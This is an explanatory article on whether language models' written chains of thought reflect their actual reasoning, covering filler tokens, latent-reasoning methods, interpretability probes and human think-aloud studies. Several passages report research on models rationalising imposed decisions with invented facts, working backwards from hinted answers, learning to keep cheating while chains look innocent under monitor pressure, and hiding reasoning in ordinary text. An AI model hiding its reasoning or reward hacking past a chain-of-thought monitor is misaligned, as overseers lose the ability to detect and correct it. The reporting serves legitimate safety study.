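To get the models to learn to use the dots, Pfau and colleagues had to train them on a mix of dots and written chains whose steps could all be done at the same time. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results usually didn't help.

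Dots also can't replace a written chain of thought in the shuffle. They let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't bring a result back to the first layer, since a dot is the same token whatever the model has computed. Pfau and colleagues explain that even a very large number of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, no fixed model can use dots to follow the five cups through every shuffle, however long.

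Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. A third model, Qwen 3, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

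The content of the filler made little difference, although scrambled numbers and letters helped less than orderly ones. A reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, could also write its own filler when the researchers showed it examples and told it not to reason in words. Its output contained no working to check, but its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 46% when it counted to 25.

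Brauer and colleagues also compared the hidden states behind dots with those behind written steps. With dots, the intermediate results were spread across the row but appeared in successively deeper layers, much as they do when the model answers immediately. With written steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory that dots give a single pass more room, while words let the model start again from a result it has already reached. It also means that writing a chain could help partly by adding positions, so an improvement doesn't prove that every written step mattered.

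*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites similar evidence from a training study, in which models that learned from random or corrupted steps did about as well as models that learned from correct ones. So on at least some tasks, a chain can be useful without containing good reasoning.

### Doing the work or defending an answer

The conflicting results make more sense if chains can serve different purposes. A model that has to follow a long shuffle needs its chain, because it can't compute the last step until it has worked out the earlier ones. A model that already knows the capital of France doesn't need a chain to answer "Paris", but it can still write a paragraph of reasons that may look just as thoughtful.

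*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a suggested answer of 4. The model wrote several steps ending in 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8, but an analysis of its internal workings indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a value that would fit.

The paper mainly argues that people shouldn't treat a chain as an explanation unless they have checked it in some other way. It used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and found that 21.7% of them, and 40% of the 35 medical papers, relied on the chain being a true account of how the model worked. Papers that rely on this assumption may still describe useful systems, but their arguments for trusting those systems are weaker than they appear.

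Other researchers reply that on hard tasks the chain is part of the computation. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor if they need the chain to do it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other researchers who similarly describe the chain as a computational state that the model stores outside itself, rather than as a message. But it also cites work by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model can therefore need the early part of a chain to reach its answer, while the rest only looks like reasoning.

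*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that models make some decisions before writing a chain of thought. The researchers gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests that might need a software tool, such as a weather service. For each request, the model wrote a chain of thought and then either used a tool or didn't. The researchers fitted a simple formula called a probe to predict this decision from the model's hidden states.

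The probe worked well even before the model had written a word. Given one request where the model would use a tool and one where it wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for both models and both sets of requests. The predictions became less accurate early in the chain and then improved again. In over 80% of cases, the prediction before the chain matched the one at its end.

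Esakkiraja and colleagues then tried to change the decision. They took the average difference between a model's hidden states when it was about to use a tool and when it was not, and added or subtracted that difference while the model was running. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Adding a difference from an unrelated task reversed none.

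One user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using a tool, it wrote the same problem in its chain, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Such weak justifications were common. When the push made Qwen3-4B use a tool on one set of requests, two other language models agreed on how to classify 58 of the chains, and they classified 53 of those as containing facts, settings or user wishes invented to support the decision.

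The experiment shows that a model can produce reasons for a decision imposed on it. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to write. The researchers kept intervening while the model wrote its chain of thought, so they may have changed the reasoning along the way rather than an earlier decision. The probe may also have picked up how obvious each request was. If the user wants the weather and there is a weather service, the probe can predict the decision from the hidden states even if the model hasn't yet made it.

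Whether to use a tool is also a simple yes-or-no question, which a model can often answer in a single pass. These results don't suggest that a model could know the final order of the cups before writing out a long shuffle. They are more worrying for decisions that a model can make quickly and then defend at length. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) suggests that these may include decisions to follow a hint. It cites a study in which probes applied before the chain began predicted whether the model would use a hint as well as a language model that read the whole chain did.

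### How readers shape the chain

At first, a chain of thought resembles the explanations in the model's training text, with full sentences and an orderly argument. This style is weak evidence that the model needs the chain to reach its answer, because the model can write the same way when it already has the answer.

A reasoning model's final answer can also leave out information that is in its chain. Young searched both for words acknowledging a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is a crude measure, because a chain can mention a hint without indicating that it made a difference, but a gap this large suggests that such omissions are common.

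Reinforcement learning can also make chains harder to read. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in it favors a clear chain. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a version of its model trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote chains that mixed languages and were often hard to follow. The company then added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the chains easier to read but slightly reduced performance, which suggests that the most readable chains were not quite the most useful to the model.

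Rewarding chains for looking good can also make them misleading. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that if a monitor penalised chains that revealed cheating, strong training against it could teach a model to keep cheating while its chains looked innocent. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have also shown that models can hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Tomek Korbak and others have therefore urged developers to protect the ability to monitor models through their chains, which they consider useful but fragile.

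## Models that reason without words

A model can also reason in its hidden states without writing the steps down, which researchers call latent reasoning. Ordinary models do some of this in every forward pass. A few experimental models do nearly all their reasoning without words, because their designers replaced the written chain with lists of numbers or invented symbols.

### Steps inside a single pass

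A model can answer "Austin" straight away when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital, or it may just have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They first broke the model's hidden states into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas.

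Features for Texas were active before the model answered, but they might not have affected the answer. The researchers therefore replaced them with features for California partway through the pass, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have led to the capital of California.

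Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total at roughly 92. Another computed the total's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

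The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it learned separately to get sums right, so its false explanation needn't be an attempt to deceive.

When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active in its middle layers. The model also planned rhymes. Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line of a poem that ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it ended the line with "habit" instead.

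These examples come from cases where the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Finding unspoken words in hidden states

A team at Anthropic later looked for the parts of a hidden state that a model could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool for this called the Jacobian lens, which works as follows:

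1. Calculate how a very small change to a hidden state would affect the final hidden states at that position and later ones.
2. Average these effects over 1,000 texts, which leaves the effect the change usually has.
3. Turn the result into a score for every token, using the model's own last step.

Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is:

token scores ≈ U × J × h

Here h is the hidden state, J is the table of average effects for that layer, and U is the table the model uses to turn a final hidden state into token scores. A high score for "spider" means that a hidden state like this one usually makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later.

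Each token therefore has its own direction among the hidden states. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the hidden states made from such small sets of directions. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Its contents become interpretable about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they mostly represent the next token.

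The lens can reveal work unrelated to the text the model is writing. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses such contents by swapping them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally continues with "8". When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it continued with "6". Such swaps produced the expected answer to 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

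Swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then found the number of legs, rather than that the direction for "spider" already contained a bit of "eight" and the swap changed the answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate step without the lens, by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied that step. Only about 10% to 15% of this representation lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping all the rest changed it in 28%. When the researchers stopped the rest from affecting the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials. For these questions, the answer seems to have depended mostly on a small part of the hidden state.

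### What the J-space is for

A model can do some things without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question about the passage.

| What the model had to do | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
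| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The model must have kept information about the language outside the J-space too, since it went on writing good Spanish. It apparently used the J-space to name the language or to infer something from it.

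The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across many layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice exam questions. But its score on questions that required linking two facts fell almost to zero, and it became much worse at translation and at writing sonnets.

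Removing these directions did much less harm to the model's performance on arithmetic word problems when it could write out its working, so Anthropic overstates the result when it says in its summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. A written plus or minus sign helps people in much the same way when their inner speech is busy.

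### Whether the hidden steps are in words

Every direction in the J-space belongs to a token, and most of the tokens that the lens finds are words or parts of words. In this sense, some of the model's hidden reasoning is verbal. But the lens doesn't find sentences. It might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may impose further structure that the lens can't detect.

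The hidden words can also be in a different language from the one the model is writing. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. When they replaced "big" with "long", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". They say the model in some sense "thinks in English", but the direction for "big" may represent largeness regardless of language and be easiest to find through the English word.

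A more basic problem with concluding that models think in words is that the lens detects only directions that lead to tokens, so it would miss a step that had no short name. The swaps also work best when the intermediate step is something like "spider" or "France". They show that models use word-linked steps for some questions, but they can't measure how much reasoning happens in some other form.

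Gurnee and colleagues offer two reasons why such steps might be common. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so storing intermediate results in a form close to tokens is convenient, and its input is mostly text. They suggest that people's thinking is less tied to language because people see, hear and move. If they are right, a model that can produce images might develop a visual part of the J-space, which researchers could look for.

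### What outside researchers concluded

The paper compares the J-space to a global workspace, an idea from a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious systems, and people become conscious of information when it becomes available to all of those systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, assess the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

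They find the parallels striking but point out several differences. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, far fewer than 25 active directions, although later analyses suggested that the directions usually belong to about six coherent ideas. The brain also sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas information in a forward pass only moves onward through the layers.

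In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers accept that some of the model's contents are especially available for reporting and reasoning. They are less sure that these contents form a single system, because the lens picks out directions that strongly affect later output, and those directions may have wide effects for unrelated reasons.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker model with public weights. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but his results were mixed. The experiments across languages worked, and those on rhymes and arithmetic failed. In two-step recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, as would be expected if the model was not really taking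 two steps. Nanda thinks his questions may have been too easy, and that mistakes in his experiments or the model's limits may explain the failures.

According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer with a small reproduction of the method, the findings don't demonstrate that Claude has subjective experiences or that it lacks them. So we don't know whether a hidden "spider" is anything like the wordless thoughts that people report when a beeper sounds.

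### Language units and reasoning units

In people, the language network is mostly inactive during reasoning. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a similar division in 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They identified each model's language units by comparing its responses to sentences and made-up words, as neuroscientists do with people. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not.

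The same method identified units specialised for reasoning in some models but not in others, so language and reasoning seem to be less consistently separate in models than in people.

Removing the J-space directions also harmed some kinds of reasoning but left the model's grammar largely intact. People with good language and impaired reasoning show a similar pattern. S.A. and G.S. showed the reverse, since they lost their grammar but could still find hidden rules. That reverse pattern is harder to test for in a model, because a model that has lost its language has no other way to answer.

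### Feeding a hidden state back in

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published a way round the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. They called it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works like this:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that starts the hidden reasoning.
2. It computes the final hidden state at the last position, which it would normally use to choose a token.
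3. The software skips that choice and feeds the hidden state back in at the first layer, as if it were the next token.
4. The model repeats this a fixed number of times.
5. A second marker switches it back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

A result can therefore return to the first layer without being reduced to a single token. The model has to learn to use this extra capacity. Hao and colleagues first trained it on written chains of reasoning, then replaced the first step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on until no written steps were left.

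They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One test used chains of made-up categories, as in this invented example:

> Every wug is a dax. Every wug is a fep. Every dax is a zop. Every fep is a lorp. Alex is a wug. Is Alex a zop or a gak?

Someone who writes "Alex is a fep" next has chosen a branch that doesn't lead to the answer. On much longer problems of this kind, Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for written chains of thought. When the researchers made the model return to words after a hidden step or two, it gave some probability to several branches at once. They suggest that the hidden states kept these branches available until the model could rule out the ones that didn't lead to the answer.

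On arithmetic word problems, however, written chains did better than Coconut, solving 42.9% of the GSM8K set compared with Coconut's 34.1%. Hidden steps may therefore work better for problems that require a search through many options than for problems with a fixed sequence of calculations. Without the gradual training on written steps, Coconut solved only 14.4% of the word problems, slightly fewer than a model trained to answer immediately.

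### Whether hidden steps follow several lines at once

A simpler method called soft thinking needs no extra training. The software doesn't choose one token, but mixes the number lists for the likeliest tokens according to their probabilities. If a model working on the sofa problem gives "back" a probability of 0.6 and "side" a probability of 0.4, the next input is:

0.6 × (list for "back") + 0.4 × (list for "side")

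*LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models mostly don't use the mixture to consider several options at once, such as both ways of turning the sofa, although in principle they could. Their next step depended mainly on the most likely token in the mixture, here "back", and the other tokens soon lost their influence. Adding some randomness to the mixture helped, presumably because the models then didn't always follow the most likely token.

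This result shows that a model doesn't necessarily pursue several lines of reasoning just because its input has room for them. It doesn't refute the account of Coconut, which was trained to use hidden states, whereas the models in the soft-thinking study were trained only on inputs of one token at a time.

### Running the same layers again

Another approach gives the model more layers to work with before each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model in 2025 with two opening layers, a block of four layers that can run repeatedly, and two closing layers. With 32 repeats, a hidden state passes through

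2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

With recurrent depth, the user can have a model repeat its computation more times for harder problems without making the model larger. This approach also needs no special training on written chains of thought.

Extra repeats helped most on difficult tasks. On GSM8K, the model solved almost nothing with one repeat and about 40% of the problems with 32. But it was also writing out its working, so the score doesn't show what the repeats could do by themselves. Later in 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues tested the model without written working. More repeats brought only small gains, and the model did far worse than when it wrote its steps down. They also looked for intermediate results in the repeated layers and found little clear evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

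### Symbols that aren't words

A model can also write its steps in symbols that mean nothing to a reader. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add new tokens to a model's vocabulary and train it to write a short string of them before its answer, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The tokens are labelled with letters that have no meaning of their own, so a solution to a problem about a car journey might begin "C, AE, F, A".

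The new tokens have no use at first, so the model learns from written chains:

1. It receives a question, a written chain and a string of new tokens, and learns to produce the answer. The researchers block the answer from drawing directly on the written chain, so anything useful in the chain has to pass through the hidden states at the new tokens.
2. It practises writing the new tokens from the question alone, with no written chain.
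3. After several rounds of both, it gets rewards for good answers, which lets it find better strings of tokens by trial.

Ramji and colleagues report that the trained models used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than models that write out their reasoning, and did about as well on competition maths, instruction following and questions that combine several facts.

These strings can carry a result back to the first layer, as words do but a row of dots cannot. The findings therefore suggest that a model can benefit from writing symbols that don't belong to any natural language.

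The models also came to use a few of the new tokens very often and most rarely, roughly as people use words. Ramji and colleagues see this frequency pattern as a sign that the tokens carry meaningful concepts. This pattern is weak evidence, since even random typing can produce "words" with a similar one.

### Written chains against hidden ones

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* that a model should keep its reasoning separate from language, as people seem to. They were inspired by research on the brain, including work by Fedorenko and Varley. Their system, PLaT, has one part that produces a series of hidden states and another that can turn each state into up to eight tokens of text. The text never goes back into the first part, so it doesn't affect the reasoning.

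They compared PLaT with Coconut, written chains and CODI, which trains a model's hidden steps to match what happens inside a model that writes its chain. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each method solved. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 128 attempts was right.

| Method | GPT-2, one attempt | Llama 1B, one attempt | Llama 3B, one attempt | Llama 3B, any of 128 attempts |
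|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 35.3 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 96.7 |
| Coconut | 32.9 | 27.5 | 28.4 | 75.9 |
| CODI | 40.2 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 83.2 |
| PLaT | 18.4 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 84.8 |

Written chains beat PLaT at every model size and on all four sets of arithmetic problems that Wang and colleagues report for these models. They also beat Coconut on GSM8K. CODI did better than written chains with the two smaller models but slightly worse with the largest. When the problems used harder numbers, the largest model solved 19.0% of them with written chains and 13.4% with CODI.

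The comparison may understate how good written chains are. The software picked tokens with a fair amount of randomness, and one unlucky token early in a written chain can spoil the rest. CODI and Coconut don't pick tokens during their hidden steps, so they avoid this risk there. The same randomness probably helps written chains over 128 attempts, because each attempt can take a different route.

Hidden steps save time. With GPT-2, a written chain took about 350 milliseconds per question, compared with 240 for CODI, 238 for PLaT and 101 for Coconut. These results all come from small models, so they don't show how the methods would compare in a model the size of today's leading ones.

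Coconut, CODI, PLaT and Abstract Chain-of-Thought show that a model can take useful reasoning steps without writing words. But in all four, the models learned to do this from written chains of thought. In this respect they resemble the patients with aphasia, who had learned their skills while they still had language.

### Checking steps that nobody can read

A person can read a written chain, though it may be incomplete. To check hidden steps, researchers need a tool that translates them, and they must trust the translation. PLaT produces text from its hidden states, but it learned to do this by imitating written solutions, so it could give a sensible-looking step and leave out something else that the hidden state contains.

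The Jacobian lens has similar limits, though it can reveal things that a model doesn't write. In one test, it showed words such as "fake" and "injection" when the model read search results that someone had tampered with. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it would reveal every plan. A well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, and a plan might depend on an idea with no one-token name.

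Such tools may work less well on models built for latent reasoning. Nanda warns that if developers train a model long enough to reason in hidden states, those states may no longer correspond clearly to human language. Researchers would also lose the written chain as a second source of evidence.

No leading developer appears to have announced a deployed model that reasons in hidden states instead of a written chain, and in mid-2026 Nanda still described such models as a future possibility. Companies don't publish the full designs of their models, so outsiders can't be certain that none is in use. Today's reasoning models still write their chains mostly in ordinary language, so the chains can be compared with what people say when they think aloud.

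## Thinking aloud in people and in models

A person who talks while solving a problem is the closest human counterpart to a model writing a chain of thought. Psychologists have long recorded this kind of speech to study thinking. They disagree about how much of the thinking it reveals and whether talking changes the result.

### Three levels of talking about a thought

In a think-aloud study, the experimenter asks people to say whatever crosses their minds as they work, without planning it or trying to make it sound good. If they fall silent, the experimenter reminds them to keep talking. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, propose that people in such studies say what they are attending to at that moment. The effect of saying it depends on how much extra work the words take:

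1. At Level 1, a person says words that she already has in mind, such as the "six" she is repeating to herself during a sum.
2. At Level 2, she finds words for something she has in mind in another form, such as an image of the sofa on its back.
3. At Level 3, she has to do more than report her thoughts, for example by selecting some of them or explaining them. Drivers who must report every traffic hazard have to keep checking whether what they see counts as one.

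Ericsson and Simon predict that talk at Levels 1 and 2 does not change the course of thinking, though finding words may slow thinking down. Explaining can change its course, because having to explain may make people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

If people can put wordless thoughts into words as they speak, a transcript of what they said isn't evidence that they were thinking in words. Transcripts are also incomplete. A person can say what came to mind but not how she retrieved it from memory, and after enough practice at a task, its intermediate steps may stop coming to mind.

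Ericsson and Simon therefore check what people say against other evidence. A woman who says only that she broke a problem into smaller goals might be guessing. But if she names particular goals that fit the problem and the rest of what she did, it is hard to see how she could have done so without having them in mind. A chain of thought passes a similar test if the model writes the correct order of the five cups after every swap, but not if it writes only that it tracked the cups carefully.

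### What talking does to performance

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no relation to how well people did (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked silently. Talking of any kind tended to make people slower.

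These results fit the theory well, though Ericsson helped to devise both the theory and the test. Thinking aloud doesn't usually make people better at a task, but a written chain made Lanham and colleagues' model much better at algebra problems. In that respect, a chain is more like explaining than thinking aloud. A person working silently can take as many steps as she needs, while a model that answers immediately has only one pass through its layers. She is therefore more like a model with latent reasoning than one that answers immediately.

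### Puzzles that talking makes harder

Talking may still do harm on some tasks, even if its average effect is near zero. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face they had seen were worse at recognising it later. They called this verbal overshadowing, and suggested that describing a face draws attention to what words can capture and away from everything else. In 2014 dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment and found the effect again, though it was much smaller when people described the face straight after seeing it.

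Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, tested whether talking also interferes with solving insight problems, in which the obvious approach fails and people are stuck until the answer comes to them suddenly. In one problem, nine pigs are in a square pen, and people must add two more square pens so that each pig has its own space. Most people try squares that line up with the first one, but one of the new squares has to stand on a corner, like a diamond.

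In the first two experiments, the researchers interrupted students after two minutes on each problem. Some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, and others did a crossword. Those who wrote solved 36% of the problems in the first experiment and 37% in the second, compared with 46% and 48% for those who did the crossword. In the second experiment, another group worked without a break and solved 51%. The writing therefore probably caused the difference, since students who had no rest did at least as well as those who did the crossword.

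The other two experiments used ordinary thinking aloud and added problems that people can solve step by step. In the last one, the success rate on insight problems was 35 percentage points lower for students who thought aloud than for silent students, but the two groups did about the same on the step-by-step problems. If talking had simply used up attention, the students who thought aloud should have done worse on both kinds. Schooler and colleagues conclude that insight depends on processes people can't report, such as a gradual build-up of activity in memory, and that talking favours the parts of a problem people can put into words.

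The drop of 35 points is probably larger than is typical, because for these experiments the researchers used the three insight problems on which writing had done the most harm in the first two experiments. When students had a hint to try a new approach if they felt stuck, thinking aloud hurt their performance on the step-by-step problems as well as on the insight problems. The researchers suggest that the hint made students search their memories for something they had missed. They say they had considered this result possible but had not firmly predicted it.

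Ericsson (2002) attributes verbal overshadowing to procedures that tell people what kind of thing to say. This could explain the results for faces and written strategies. It is less convincing for the last two experiments, in which students were told to say whatever crossed their minds.

Several later studies failed to find that thinking aloud hurts insight. Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *When Distraction Helps*, offer a possible reason. They gave 96 people three visual puzzles, including the pigs, and up to seven and a half minutes for each. Halfway through, people who thought aloud were well behind those who worked silently, but by the end they had solved 56% of the puzzles, compared with 53% for the silent group. A study that allows ten minutes per puzzle could therefore miss the effect.

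People who repeatedly counted aloud from one to seven solved more of the puzzles than those who worked silently. Hearing someone else count also helped. If inner speech can interfere with insight, keeping it busy should help. But the result is less certain than the statistics suggest, because Ball and colleagues treated each person's three puzzles as if three different people had attempted them, and they examined the halfway point after noticing the pattern in a graph.

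In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes reanalysed earlier experiments and found that some researchers had wrongly concluded there was no such effect. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (2025) reports that thinking aloud made an insight problem harder and a step-by-step problem much easier. Talking probably interferes with solving some insight problems, especially visual ones, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

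People may be able to describe an insight and reuse it once they have had it, even if they couldn't have said how they first found it. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* reports an experiment with 189 people who thought aloud while correcting equations made of matchsticks. For example, VI = VII + I becomes true if you move one match to make VII = VI + I. People whose five puzzles all had the same kind of solution improved faster than people whose puzzles varied. As they improved, they talked more and were more likely to say what kind of puzzle they were facing.

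### Reasons that people give afterwards

People can also wrongly explain choices they have already made. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

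A shopper who said that her pair felt softer may have been telling the truth about how it felt, but she was mistaken about why she preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by remembering what did. In several of their studies, observers who had only heard about the situation were as good as the participants at identifying what had influenced the participants. Ericsson and Simon accept this but say that the researchers asked about things people had never attended to, so the participants could only guess.

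Norman Maier had done something similar in 1931, when he gave people a seemingly accidental hint while they worked on an insight problem. According to Schooler and colleagues, people who could describe building the solution step by step also mentioned the hint. Those who said the answer had come suddenly showed no sign of having noticed it.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would even defend a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Three times in each session, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

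People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. Their reasons were about as detailed and confident as the reasons people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. It shows that people can give a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with their original choice, though they may still have had a reason for that choice.

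### How far this resembles an unfaithful chain

The stocking experiment closely resembles Turpin and colleagues', in which models favoured answers in a certain position but gave other reasons in their chains of thought. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation also fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers. The model had learned how people say they add, just as the shoppers had presumably learned what people look for in stockings.

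The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons couldn't have affected the choice. But a model writes its chain before its answer, and the chain may change that answer.

A 1991 study of strawberry jam by Wilson and Schooler is closer in this respect. People who tasted several jams and then rated them agreed quite well with expert tasters. Those who wrote down reasons for their preferences before rating agreed much less, and their ratings closely matched their reasons. Like a chain of thought that argues for a hinted answer, these reasons may have left out much of what the person had responded to, but they also seem to have changed the ratings.

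The word "unaware" is also hard to apply to a model. The shoppers had probably never considered position, and Maier's participants may never have noticed his hint. A hint given to a model is part of its input, and later passes can use it whether or not the chain of thought mentions it. It is not useful to compare how often models' chains of thought mention hints with how often Johansson's participants noticed the swaps, because mentioning an influence is different from detecting a trick.

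### Tasks on which thinking does harm

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether a chain of thought harms models on the same tasks on which thinking harms people. They adapted six tasks from psychology:

- **Letter strings.** The model sees 15 strings that follow hidden rules and judges whether a new string follows them too.
- **Faces.** It sees a face and has to find the same person among five pictures that all fit the same description.
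- **Vehicles.** It learns which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to. A simple rule works for eight of them, but only the licence plates identify all ten.
- **Contradictions.** It judges whether two statements contradict each other.
- **Tilted cups.** It judges how much water a cup needs if the water is to reach the rim at the same angle as in another cup.
- **Apartments.** It reads many statements about four apartments and chooses the best one.

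The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Lower numbers are better for the vehicles and higher numbers for everything else.

| Task | Answering immediately | With a chain | Worse with a chain, as in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 87.5% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | Yes |
| Vehicles (rounds needed to learn all ten) | 2.9 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Contradictions (one of three sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% | No |
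| Tilted cups | 38% | 40% | No |
| Apartments (when the best one stood out most) | 80% | 87% | No |

Most of the other models also did worse on the letter strings with a chain of thought, and all of them did at least slightly worse on the faces and the vehicles. Results for the contradictions and apartments were mixed. Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared it with GPT-4o. That comparison gave the largest drop they report for the letter strings, 36.3 percentage points, but these are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

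The vehicle task provides the best evidence that people and models use a similar strategy. People asked to explain their answers tend to look for a general rule, which slows them down when there are exceptions. GPT-4o with a chain got stuck at about eight out of ten, which is the number of vehicles that fit the rule. With firm instructions to match the licence plates, the chain no longer harmed models' performance. This suggests that the chain had led models to a poor method even though they could use a better one while writing.

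Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatches to differences between people and models. The people who chose apartments saw 48 statements for four seconds each and couldn't hold them all in mind, whereas a model can go back to every statement in its text. Models have also learned from far more formal logic than the people who judged the contradictions, and they lack people's experience of handling cups. In the apartment task, the effect in people may also have been small. The original study found that people chose better after a distracting task than after careful thought, but a large replication in 2015 found no such advantage.

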